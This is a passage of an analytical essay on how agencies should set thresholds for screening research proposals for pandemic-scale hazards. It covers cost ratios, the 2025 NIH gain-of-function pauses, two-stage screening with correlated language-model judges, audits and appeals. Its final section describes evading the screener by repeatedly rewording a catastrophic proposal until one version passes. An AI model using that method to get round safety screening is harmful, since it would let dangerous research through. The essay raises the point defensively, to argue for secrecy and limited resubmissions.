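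The example is misleading, though, because it depends on the unstated assumption that ten plans a year each have a 1% chance of killing everyone, which adds up to nearly a 10% chance of extinction every year. Making the harm 800 times larger also requires estimating how likely that larger harm is. If only one research-caused pandemic in 10,000 would kill everyone, that possibility raises the average number of deaths per miss from 100,000 to 108,000. The ratio rises from about 770 to 830, which changes hardly any decisions.

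That reply fails if we count future generations. If extinction would also prevent a thousand trillion future lives, and each counts as much as a life today, the average loss from a miss rises to about a billion lives. That is nearly 8 million times the loss from a false alarm, so the rule again stops everything.

Some people accept a version of this conclusion. Strong forms of the precautionary principle require anyone who wants to do something new to show that it is safe. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend this requirement in *The Precautionary Principle*, but only for risks of total ruin. Their main argument is that small risks add up when they are repeated. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending everything, doing it once may look reasonable, but the chance of surviving a thousand such actions is only about 37%. No benefit can make up for ruin, because nobody is left to enjoy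 it. A stopped experiment, by contrast, can start again once people understand it better.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005) and earlier work. Stopping something also carries risks, so a principle that forbids every risky action forbids stopping too, and offers no guidance. Sunstein argues that people think it offers guidance because they notice some risks and overlook others. In research screening, the overlooked risk is losing the vaccines, drugs and early warnings that the stopped work would have produced. Microbiologists made the same point about the 2026 US policy. Infection Control Today reports that Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research to detect, prevent, and treat illness".

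Sunstein's objection defeats the strong precautionary principle as a general rule, but it doesn't show that a missed hazard and a false alarm are equally bad. Natural pandemics have killed tens of millions of people but have never come close to killing everyone, while an engineered one might be worse. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that people take the precautions' downsides into account. Under US government policy, reviewers similarly weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against the harm it could do, and agencies can ask for a faster review in a declared emergency.

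Another objection is to multiplying probability by harm. If a large enough harm can make up for any probability, however small, then whoever describes the largest disaster wins the argument. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) makes fun of this reasoning. In it, an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however little he believes, the mugger can name a reward big enough to make the bet worthwhile. An opponent of some line of research could do the same with a far-fetched story about the end of the world.

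One answer is to ignore probabilities below some limit. In the 18th century the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day. He reasoned that such men don't worry about that risk. His limit is also the base rate in the running example. If catastrophic plans were slightly rarer, at 9 in 100,000, someone who followed Buffon and judged unscreened plans one at a time would ignore the danger in each, and all nine catastrophic plans in every 100,000 would go ahead. Small risks add up over many plans, so any limit has to apply to the whole programme of research, not to each plan separately. The US policy has this problem when it excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

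For far-fetched stories, at least, a better answer is to apply Sunstein's point. If nobody can describe how a project would cause the disaster, it's about as easy to imagine that stopping the project would cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out. They don't cancel out for a plan to make bird flu spread through the air, because the route to disaster is clear.

### How far to trust a "safe" verdict

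Tiny probabilities have another weakness, which is that people get them from arguments, and arguments can be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the chance of a catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. The full probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

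A report may put the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The true risk is then about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

Ord and colleagues collected what evidence they could on how common mistakes are. One statistical model suggests that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Many of these errors would not change a paper's conclusion, but the retraction rate probably underestimates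 serious flaws, since a paper is retracted only if someone spots the problem.

"Probing the Improbable" divides mistakes into three kinds: in the calculations, in the model and in the underlying theory. Its example of a bad model is Castle Bravo, a 1954 US nuclear test. The designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The mousepox experiment was arguably a biological mistake of the same kind.

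The main test case is particle physics. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists calculated that the chance of its producing a type of matter that could consume the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, and even if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated. The physicists had in fact made a mistake. They treated the Earth's survival of natural collisions as evidence of safety without allowing for survivorship bias. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, under one in a trillion per year, so the collider was apparently safe all along, although the original argument had not shown it.

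Physicists can be even more confident than that. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study of black holes for the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned probabilities below 10^−40 at an Oxford conference. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a simple error in the calculation would be 10^37 times larger.

Ord and colleagues showed how much confidence it would take to call the Large Hadron Collider safe. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and only one such safety argument in 10,000 is seriously flawed, the chance of the collider destroying the Earth if the argument were flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to be that sure and thought the safety report should not be the last word, though they did not conclude that the collider was dangerous.

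A biosecurity reviewer can use the same formula with less extreme numbers. Suppose a reviewer reads a flagged plan and writes that the chance of disaster is negligible because the modified virus can't infect people. If that argument is flawed, the reviewer knows only that the screener flagged the plan, which leaves a 1 in 112 chance that it is catastrophic. With the earlier threshold of 1 in 770, the plan should go ahead only if fewer than about one in seven such arguments are flawed. That limit is almost the same whether "negligible" means one in a million or one in a billion.

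A second, independent argument for safety greatly reduces the chance of error. The black hole study had three such arguments, each of which would hold even if the earlier ones failed. If a reviewer can also argue that an existing vaccine would stop the virus, and each argument has a one in seven chance of being wrong, both will be wrong only one time in 49. But biological arguments may not be independent. In the mousepox experiment, a single added gene made the virus deadlier to ordinary mice and also let it overcome immunity.

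Raising a low probability because the reasoning behind it might be wrong is not conservatism bias, since the reviewer would raise it even if the stakes were trivial. The same correction should lower an estimate that a project is 99.9% certain to end in disaster. The adjustment becomes bias when a reviewer has already allowed for flawed reasoning and then adds a further margin because the outcome is frightening.

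One objection is that the argument proves too much, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that a risk estimate of one in a billion should be taken at face value, the 10% chance that they were right would raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

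### The 2025 review of gain-of-function grants

The halt to federal funding that the White House ordered in May 2025 shows these disagreements in practice. On 18 June, NIH (2025) told all its grant holders to search their own work by 30 June for dangerous gain-of-function research that the agency had missed. NIH would not consider requests for exceptions for projects it judged to meet the definition. The short deadline and lack of appeal gave scientists and officials little chance to correct a false alarm.

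By late July, NIH had suspended about 40 projects, 22 of them on tuberculosis. Treatment Action Group reviewed those 22 and found that NIH had put 12 in the category for making an agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect. The group says most of the 22 used common techniques to find the genes that already let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and some aimed to weaken the bacterium. If this is right, officials mistook research on drug resistance for research that creates it, as a keyword filter does. The group is hardly neutral, but it describes the projects specifically enough for others to check.

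Treatment Action Group, citing the *Washington Post*, says that Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the list of paused projects after the agency's own reviewers had judged them safe. In a statement reposted by OncoDaily, NIH defended the full list, saying that the order covered every project that could *potentially* meet the definition and that the pause was temporary.

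Both positions can make sense under the cost rule. A short pause does little harm, so a low threshold is justified, and a cautious agency should want a longer list. But the reviewers had information that lowered the probability of a hazard for particular projects, and any threshold works worse if that information is ignored.

The published counts cover suspensions, so they don't show how many were false alarms. As a rough test, if a miss is 770 times as bad as wrongly cancelling a project, then cancelling 40 projects would be justified if there were better than about a 1 in 20 chance that one of them was catastrophic. If the ratio is only 77, the chance would have to be better than about even. Treatment Action Group thinks the tuberculosis studies pose no substantial risk compared with the disease itself. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations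 that the suspensions included work long recognised as essential to public health and would hold back treatments and diagnostics. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defended an outright ban on the grounds that dangerous gain-of-function research can significantly endanger American lives. The critics focus mainly on the harm from a false alarm (C_FP) and NIH on the harm from a miss (C_FN), and neither side has published an estimate of the ratio.

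The case for a long list also depends on the pause being short, but the pause lasts until NIH has written its own rules. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), agencies have 120 days from the policy's release to write their rules, but the policy itself gives them 180. A tuberculosis project that NIH suspended in July 2025 and has not allowed to resume would be idle for about 16 months if NIH meets the earlier deadline, or about 18 if it meets the later one.

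## Ways to set the threshold

An operator has to set a threshold even if nobody has agreed how much worse a missed hazard is than a false alarm. One rule is to minimise the total expected harm from both mistakes. Another is to require a minimum sensitivity and accept however many false alarms follow. Reviewers can also read the highest-scoring files until they run out of time.

The table applies each rule to the running example, using the earlier model of normally distributed scores. The cost rule assumes that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm (one unnecessary review). The sensitivity rule requires 95% sensitivity, and the capacity rule assumes that reviewers can read about 208 files a year. The last three columns give the total harm, counted in false alarms, if a miss is really 100, 1,000 or 10,000 times as bad.

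| Rule | False alarms | Catastrophic plans caught | Total harm at 100 | At 1,000 | At 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected cost | 730 | 8.8 | 850 | 1,950 | 12,900 |
| Sensitivity of at least 95% | 2,480 | 9.5 | 2,500 | 3,000 | 7,500 |
| Review what capacity allows | 200 | 7.7 | 430 | 2,500 | 23,500 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The cost rule does best in the "1,000" column because that is the ratio it assumes. If a miss is only 100 times as bad as a false alarm, requiring 95% sensitivity does more harm than having no screener.

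Doctors make the same kind of comparison when they disagree about costs. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, recommends comparing a model's net benefit over a range of plausible thresholds, alongside simple policies such as treating everyone or no one. *Preparing for the bedside*, a study of postpartum depression, gives the usual formula, where *P* is the probability at which a doctor would act:

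net benefit = (true positives ÷ *n*) − (false positives ÷ *n*) × *P* ÷ (1 − *P*)

At a ratio of 1,000, the last factor is 1/1,000, so the cost rule's 730 false alarms offset 0.73 of a hit. The screener is then as useful as one that catches about eight catastrophic plans a year with no false alarms.

### Minimising expected cost

To use the cost rule, an operator needs the cost ratio and a believable probability for each plan. That probability depends on the base rate, and a tenfold error in the base rate matters as much as a tenfold error in the ratio. The table's last three columns therefore also show roughly the results if the ratio is 1,000 but the pool contains 1, 10 or 100 catastrophic plans. These counts cover the plausible range given earlier, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

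Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, object that it is sometimes "difficult or immoral" to put numbers on the harm from each kind of error, and that experts often can't supply them. As a fallback, they mention weighting each miss, relative to a false alarm, by the number of common cases for each rare one. In the running example, a miss would then count as much as 9,999 false alarms, and the screener would raise about 3,560 false alarms to catch 9.6 catastrophic plans. The fallback gives the two error rates equal weight, but if catastrophic plans became ten times rarer, each miss would count as ten times worse, even though a pandemic would kill just as many people.

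Every threshold implies a ratio between how bad a miss is and how bad an unnecessary review is, even if the operator never chooses one. At the running example's threshold, a borderline plan has a 1 in 1,500 chance of being catastrophic, so the operator is acting as if a miss were about 1,500 times as bad as an unnecessary review. An operator who finds that ratio absurd has a reason to move the threshold.

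### Requiring a minimum sensitivity

An operator can set the threshold by limiting the more serious error, then making the other as small as possible. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach, and it was developed for testing hypotheses. For example, the operator could require the screener to catch 95% of catastrophic plans, then minimize false alarms. Setting this rule doesn't require knowing the base rate or how much worse a missed plan is than a false alarm.

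Setting a threshold to catch a given share of hazards requires more known hazards than one might expect. A threshold lowered just until the screener catches 95% of the hazards in a test set may catch fewer than 95% of new ones. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried the equivalent on 1,000 simulated data sets with a 5% limit on the more serious type of error, which in screening is a missed hazard. Only about half of the resulting classifiers met the limit on new data, because chance made the test cases look a little easier or harder than average. Cross-validation, which splits the data and tests each part in turn, did no better.

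Their remedy is to set aside some known cases, rank them by score and choose a threshold low enough that the true error rate will exceed the limit at most, say, 5% of the time. For 90% sensitivity, an operator with 29 known hazards has to set the threshold at the lowest score. With 46, the operator can use the second-lowest. This protection adds many false alarms when known cases are scarce. Under the normal model, the lowest of 29 hazards typically scores so close to harmless work that the screener would raise more than 5,000 false alarms, compared with 1,000 if the operator knew the exact threshold for 90% sensitivity.

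The guarantee also assumes that future hazards will resemble the known ones. Because the rule ignores the base rate, an operator would still have to deal with those false alarms even in a field with no catastrophic research.

*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) offers a version that limits both errors by leaving some cases undecided. The screener clears plans with low scores, flags those with high scores as hazardous, and refers those between the two thresholds to an expert. Suppose an operator wants it to clear at most 10% of the catastrophic plans it decides and flag at most about 0.1% of the harmless ones. Under the normal model, it would on average flag 107 plans, 7 of them catastrophic. It would refer about 1,340 plans to experts, including 2.2 catastrophic ones, and clear the rest, including 0.8 catastrophic ones. The limits hold even if the base rate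 changes, provided that the plans within each class still look the same. But they cover only the plans that the screener decides, so the outcome for the 2.2 catastrophic plans it refers depends on the experts.

### Reading as many files as capacity allows

The simplest rule is to review files from the highest score down until the reviewers run out of time. At three hours each, 208 files take about 620 hours, a little over a third of one full-time job. Under the normal model, the 208 highest-scoring files include 7.7 of the ten catastrophic plans, a sensitivity of about 77%.

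This rule requires only a ranking, so an operator could adopt it immediately, even with a score that can't be interpreted as a probability. Its weakness is that the workload stays the same when the number of catastrophic plans changes. If the pool contained 100 catastrophic plans, reviewers would still read about 208 files, and 27 of the catastrophic plans would go ahead unread. If the numbers of catastrophic and non-catastrophic plans both doubled, sensitivity would fall from 77% to about 69%, even though nobody had decided to accept more risk.

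The rule is also sensitive to timing. Plans arrive all year, so in practice reviewers might review the four highest-scoring plans each week. If a newly published technique led to five dangerous plans in the same week, at least one would go unreviewed, even if it scored higher than every plan from the week before.

*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) examines the hospital version of this problem, in which a model recommends more patients for intensive care than there are beds. In its case studies, a fixed limit such as three beds reduces the model's benefit, and allowing staff to convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of it. A research agency could similarly keep a few outside experts on call to help in weeks with unusually high scores.

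### Adding a second stage

The operator can run a second, slower check on the flagged plans instead of moving the threshold. Suppose a model reads each of the 1,009 in full, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If its errors are independent of the screener's, it flags 8.1 of the nine catastrophic plans and 50 of the 1,000 harmless ones. That leaves about 58 plans, with a precision of 14%. The two stages together have a sensitivity of 81% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Raising the original screener's threshold could achieve the same false-positive rate without a second check, but sensitivity would fall to about 62%.

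If the 951 discarded files go ahead unread, the operator avoids 950 unnecessary reviews a year but misses an average of 0.9 catastrophic plans. That is worthwhile only if missing a plan is less than about 1,050 times as bad as doing an unnecessary three-hour review, which is hard to believe when the plan might start a pandemic. If there are enough reviewers to read all 1,009 files, it is better to use the second score to decide which to read first.

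Reviewers tend to overlook rare targets. At the miss rates from the tool-search experiments, they would recognise about 6.8 catastrophic plans in the short queue and 6.3 in the long one. They might therefore catch more hazards if some files are discarded, as long as the short queue does contain such a high proportion of catastrophic plans.

*A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) compares both policies in a test for eye disease caused by diabetes. When the second model could not overrule a referral by the first, the system caught 98.99% of patients who needed a specialist and correctly cleared 84.37% of the others. Letting the second model overrule referrals raised the share correctly cleared to 92.18%, but the system then caught 94.97% of the patients who needed a specialist, missing 15 of 298 instead of 3. The paper's preferred policy is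 the more cautious one.

Neither policy helps with hazards that the first stage doesn't flag. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, point out that a poor first test undermines the whole sequence even if the second is excellent. The danger is greatest for unfamiliar hazards. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested this in web security by putting low-compute filters in front of Jev, a commercial classifier. On one type of attack that was not in the training data, Jev alone escalated 99% of attacks. With a simple text-matching filter in front, passing on the top 20% of traffic, the pair escalated 19%. With a hand-written rule set as the first stage instead, the pair escalated 97%, but it caught only 29% of attacks that bypass a login, because the rules treated most of those requests as entirely normal.

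### When both stages make the same mistakes

The 14% precision depends on independence, which is assumed for convenience. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that medical researchers often make this assumption because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers don't usually report how their tests depend on each other.

The correction is short. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, multiplies the two rates as usual and then adds a covariance, a measure of how often the tests err together. For harmless plans, with false-positive rates *f*₁ and *f*₂ and an error correlation of *r*, this gives:

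share flagged by both = *f*₁*f*₂ + *r* × √(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁) × *f*₂(1 − *f*₂))

With rates of 1% and 5%, the first term is only 0.05%, so even a weak correlation adds much more than that. The table uses the same correlation for harmless and catastrophic plans.

| Error correlation | Catastrophic plans kept | False alarms kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 50 | 14% |
| 0.07 | 8.2 | 200 | 3.9% |
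| 0.21 | 8.3 | 505 | 1.6% |
| 0.44 (the maximum here) | 8.5 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

Correlation slightly increases the number of hazards kept because, as *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains, positive dependence makes the second test more sensitive among cases the first has flagged. But false alarms increase much faster. At 0.21, they dilute the queue so much that reviewers who missed 30% of hazards would recognise only 5.8 catastrophic plans, fewer than without the second stage.

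The correlations of 0.07 and 0.21 come from real language models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two answers and checked their choices against trusted labels. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them worth about as much as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. When a leading model was paired with a small one, the correlation was only 0.07.

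These judges were comparing answers, not screening for research that could cause a pandemic, and correlations between very rare errors may differ. Still, the results suggest that a second opinion from another top model adds less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors. It found more overlap between models from the same developer, whereas Hossain and colleagues found about as much between companies as within one. *BioFirewall* treats agreement among three Claude models as weak evidence because models can share errors.

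A second stage is most useful when the first is confidently wrong, but those may be the cases where the two stages are most likely to make the same mistake. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Jev and several language models grade texts that people had already graded. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the mistake, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model saved a lot of money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

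An operator who wants the two stages' errors to be independent should probably give the second stage different information instead of a different model. If the screener reads abstracts, the second stage could read the methods, or look up the laboratory's safety level and the exact strain. A virus that sounds dangerous in an abstract may turn out to be a weakened vaccine strain, and two models reading the same abstract would both miss that.

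### Matching the response to the probability

So far a flagged plan has faced either a full review or nothing. A cheaper response justifies a lower threshold. In general, a response is worthwhile if the probability that the plan is catastrophic exceeds:

cost of responding needlessly ÷ harm that the response would prevent

Suppose, as in the tuberculosis example, that missing a catastrophic plan is 770 times as bad as halting a harmless one. Suppose also that asking the researcher a question does a thousandth as much harm as a halt and uncovers the danger one time in ten. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the probability that a plan is catastrophic is above 1 in 77,000. That threshold is well below the base rate, so every applicant should get the question. The US policy roughly does this by requiring lead scientists to state in writing whether their project might qualify.

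If the agency could not require extra containment, it would halt any plan with more than about a 1 in 770 chance of catastrophe. Containment, such as moving the work to a more secure laboratory, might cost a fifth as much as a halt and remove half the risk, which would make it worthwhile above about 1 in 1,900. Choosing a halt over containment would add the other four-fifths of the cost and remove the other half of the risk, so a halt would be worthwhile only above about 1 in 480. A plan with a 1 in 600 chance could therefore continue in a more secure laboratory instead of being halted.

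*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from a centre at the research organisation RAND, uses graded responses to decide what to publish. Researchers fill in a form in under half an hour at the proposal stage, and another in about an hour once the project is under way. They score likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5, and a grid combines the two scores into one of four risk levels. Work at the lowest level proceeds freely, while work at the highest may have to stop. In one example, a project with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 continues, but the researchers leave out the methods and sensitive data when they publish.

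According to the framework, such grids work badly for rare, severe events. A probability of 0.01% and one of 1% can fall in the same box, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. In the running example, those are almost exactly the probabilities for a random plan and an average flagged one, so the grid would discard most of the information from the screener. RAND recommends direct calculation for such events.

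### When more information helps

An expert review can only help if it might change the decision. Doctors have used this idea since 1980, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked under what conditions a patient should be tested, treated without a test, or neither. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* describes how having a test available splits the single threshold for treatment into two. Even a positive result would not justify treatment below the lower threshold, and even a negative result would not justify withholding it above the upper one.

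The two thresholds are the odds at which the agency would act, divided by the likelihood ratio for a positive result and by the ratio for a negative result, as *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains. A reviewer who recognises 70% of catastrophic plans and wrongly calls 20% of harmless ones hazardous has likelihood ratios of 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5 for "hazardous" and 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375 for "safe". The table shows when the reviewer's verdict should decide whether the agency acts, if the cost of the review is left out.

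| A miss is this many times as bad as a wrongful halt | Go ahead without review | Follow the reviewer's verdict | Halt whatever the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | below 1 in 270 | 1 in 270 to 1 in 30 | above 1 in 30 |
| 770 | below 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 2,700 to 1 in 290 | above 1 in 290 |

On average, a flagged plan has a 1 in 112 chance of being catastrophic. If missing a catastrophic plan does 77 times as much harm as a wrongful halt, the review is well worth having. Letting all 1,009 flagged plans proceed would do as much harm as 693 wrongful halts. Following the reviewer's decisions reduces that to about 408, because it leads to 200 wrongful halts and 2.7 missed catastrophic plans, which do as much harm as another 208 wrongful halts.

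If the ratio is 770, the same review is useless for an average flagged plan. This reviewer misses so many hazards that a verdict of "safe" reduces the chance of a hazard only to about 1 in 297, which is still too high to proceed. A better reviewer, who missed 10% of hazards and wrongly confirmed 5% of safe plans, could reduce it to about 1 in 1,050, and the plan could go ahead. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* similarly concludes that there is no need to run a tuberculosis test on a patient who is already very likely to have the disease, because a negative result should not stop treatment.

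An agency that sets a very high ratio thus has the most to gain from better reviews, because without them it must either halt nearly everything the screener flags or accept a risk it has said is unacceptable. A week's delay to ask about a strain does some harm, but far less than a mistaken halt. Seeking more information is a poor choice when no available answer would change anyone's mind, or when the only way to get it is to do the dangerous experiment.

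### Auditing files that nobody flagged

In the running example, one of the 98,991 cleared plans is catastrophic. A random audit of 1,000 cleared plans has only about a 1% chance of including it, and the auditor would still have to recognise it. A clean result is also weak evidence, because by the rule of three it is consistent with nearly 300 catastrophic plans among those cleared.

If the audit did find a missed plan, the result would be almost as hard to interpret. Each audited file represents about 99 cleared files, so an operator who found one catastrophic plan would estimate that the screener had missed 99. Under the US policy, up to a quarter of "no" answers are audited. Auditing a quarter of these files would give a much better chance, 25%, of including the missed plan, but it would take about 74,000 hours at three hours a file.

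Reading the plans just below the threshold is more efficient than sampling at random. Under the normal model, the next 1,000 by score contain 0.4 catastrophic plans on average, about forty times as many as a random 1,000. But this audit relies on the scores it is supposed to check. A hazard that the screener fails to detect at all may score the same as ordinary plant biology, and only a random sample gives it a fair chance of being read. So an operator with time for 1,000 extra files might take 800 from just below the threshold and 200 at random, though the exact split is a guess.

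Random audits can reveal more about common mistakes than about rare ones. If 1% of cleared plans were dual-use research of concern, a random sample of 1,000 cleared plans would include about ten, enough to show which subjects the screener handles badly. The sample also corrects a bias in the records. Fanshawe and colleagues warn that estimates of a test's accuracy are generally biased if some patients get the follow-up test only because of an earlier result. Reviewing only flagged plans is an extreme case of this problem, because the screener's result alone determines which plans are reviewed.

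### Recalibrating when the models or the research change

A threshold that worked last year may not work after a software update. If an update raises every harmless plan's score by half a standard deviation, false alarms rise from 1,000 to about 3,400, and everyone notices. If it instead lowers every catastrophic plan's score by the same amount, sensitivity falls from 90% to 78%, but the total number of flags drops by only about one a year, so counting flags won't reveal the loss.

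Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, measured such a failure in a different kind of screening. They had 23 language models rewrite 4,000 abstracts from a scientific journal, then trained detectors to recognise the rewrites and set them to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models caught at least 85% of the next model's rewrites in 18 of 20 cases. But they caught only 26.6% for GPT-5, and 3.8% for Meta's Muse Glimmer after catching more than 99% for the model just before it.

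The failures came suddenly at a few releases, so a yearly check could leave a broken detector in use for months. Nakajima and Mizuno recommend checking at every new release, and suggest measuring how much the new model's vocabulary differs from its predecessors' as an early warning. A research screener faces similar sudden failures when its own model changes, when scientists start writing proposals with a new model, or when a new technique changes the words they use for old experiments. The operator can keep a fixed set of known hazards and ordinary plans, test the screener on it after each change, and add new cases as the research develops.

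Adding a new detector for each change and keeping all the old ones can produce many false alarms. When Nakajima and Mizuno flagged any abstract that at least one of their 23 detectors flagged, they caught nearly every rewrite but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts. At that rate, the running example would produce about 11,900 false alarms. A single detector trained on all 23 models kept the false-alarm rate below 1% but missed a third of the Muse Glimmer rewrites.

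### Appeals

If an agency halts every plan that reviewers confirm, it stops about 200 harmless projects a year along with six catastrophic ones. The affected scientists need a way to challenge the decision, and they often have the facts that would settle it.

An appeal works best if it brings in new facts. If the panel only rereads the same file, the case for an appeal depends on how much worse a miss is than a wrongful halt. Suppose an independent panel upholds 90% of correct halts and 5% of wrongful ones. On average, it releases 190 harmless projects and 0.6 catastrophic ones, which is a good trade only if a miss is less than about 300 times as bad as a wrongful halt. New evidence that the strain can't infect people can justify release even if a miss is far worse than that. The panel should not include the original reviewers or rely on the model that produced the flag, because it would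 otherwise tend to repeat their mistakes.

Appeals correct only false alarms, because scientists don't appeal when they are cleared. An agency that adjusted its threshold only in response to appeals would gradually become more lenient. It could balance this by letting a reviewer or a worried colleague challenge a clearance. Successful appeals also help with recalibration, because each one provides a harmless plan and an explanation of why it looked dangerous.

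The need for appeals depends on the base rate. According to Nakajima and Mizuno, the AI conference NeurIPS used a commercial detector of AI-written text on one of its tracks in 2026 and rejected 178 papers without review, 18.4% of the total. They found that the detector wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 older, human-written abstracts. If it did as well on the conference's papers, the expected number of false alarms among the 178 would be less than one. In the running example, 97% of confirmed plans are harmless, so a decision without appeal would be much harder to defend. Even at the conference, an innocent author may have to disprove the verdict.

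### Who chooses the cost ratio

If nobody chooses the ratio deliberately, the default threshold determines it. That default may be a score of 3 out of 5 that a software developer picked because it sounded reasonable.

Scientists understand best what would be lost if research were halted, but they would also bear much of that loss, and many of them want the work to proceed. Biosecurity officials are more likely to be blamed if screening misses a dangerous project. The public would suffer most from a pandemic or the lack of a vaccine, but few people will see a research plan. In RAND's framework, researchers describe the hazards, their organisation's leaders decide, and a board of experts advises in difficult cases. This keeps decisions quick and within the organisation doing the research, but the leaders answer to an organisation that wants to publish.

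For publicly funded research, there is a good case for having experts estimate the probability that a plan is catastrophic and having a body accountable to the public set the ratio. The experts would then have less reason to inflate a probability because the outcome frightens them. A legislature could set the ratio, though it might prefer to approve a range and leave the details to a national board, since the harm done by a halt varies so much from project to project.

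Asking people for such numbers has been tried in medicine. *Application of GRADE* describes how panel members for an allergy guideline were asked how likely the allergy would have to be before they treated it, and how unlikely before they stopped testing. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* tries to derive thresholds from doctors' intuitions, because doctors usually weigh harms and benefits intuitively. But *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on the best method, and notes that thresholds vary with how individual doctors and patients weigh each risk.

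A research board could ask its members how many harmless projects they would halt to stop one catastrophic one. If half said 77 and half said 7,700, an average would hide the disagreement. It would be more useful to apply each number to the projects under review and see which projects get a different decision. The board would need to debate only those projects, because the rest would proceed or stop under either number.

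### Whether to publish the threshold

Publishing the threshold would let scientists predict how an agency will treat their work and challenge a decision that breaks the agency's own rules. Outsiders could check whether the agency applies the same standard to a tuberculosis study as to a flu study. They could also see the value judgement behind the threshold, which officials can otherwise present as a technical setting.

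The argument against is that people could design proposals to pass. Suppose someone with a catastrophic plan can run the screener privately, and each new wording has an independent 90% chance of being flagged. After 22 attempts, there is a 90% chance that at least one version gets through. Real attempts would not be independent, but an author who could see the scores would learn from each failure and might need fewer attempts.

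That argument applies mainly to the screener's prompt, keywords and cut-off score, and to unlimited access to the screener. It applies much less to the cost ratio. A scientist who knows that an agency halts projects above a probability of 1 in 770 still doesn't know what probability the reviewers will assign to a particular plan. An agency could therefore publish the ratio, the probability thresholds and the measured error rates, while keeping the prompt and test cases private and limiting resubmissions. Honest scientists would lose the chance to check a draft for innocent wording that sets off a flag. They could still ask the agency before applying, and the agency would have a record of who had asked and how often.
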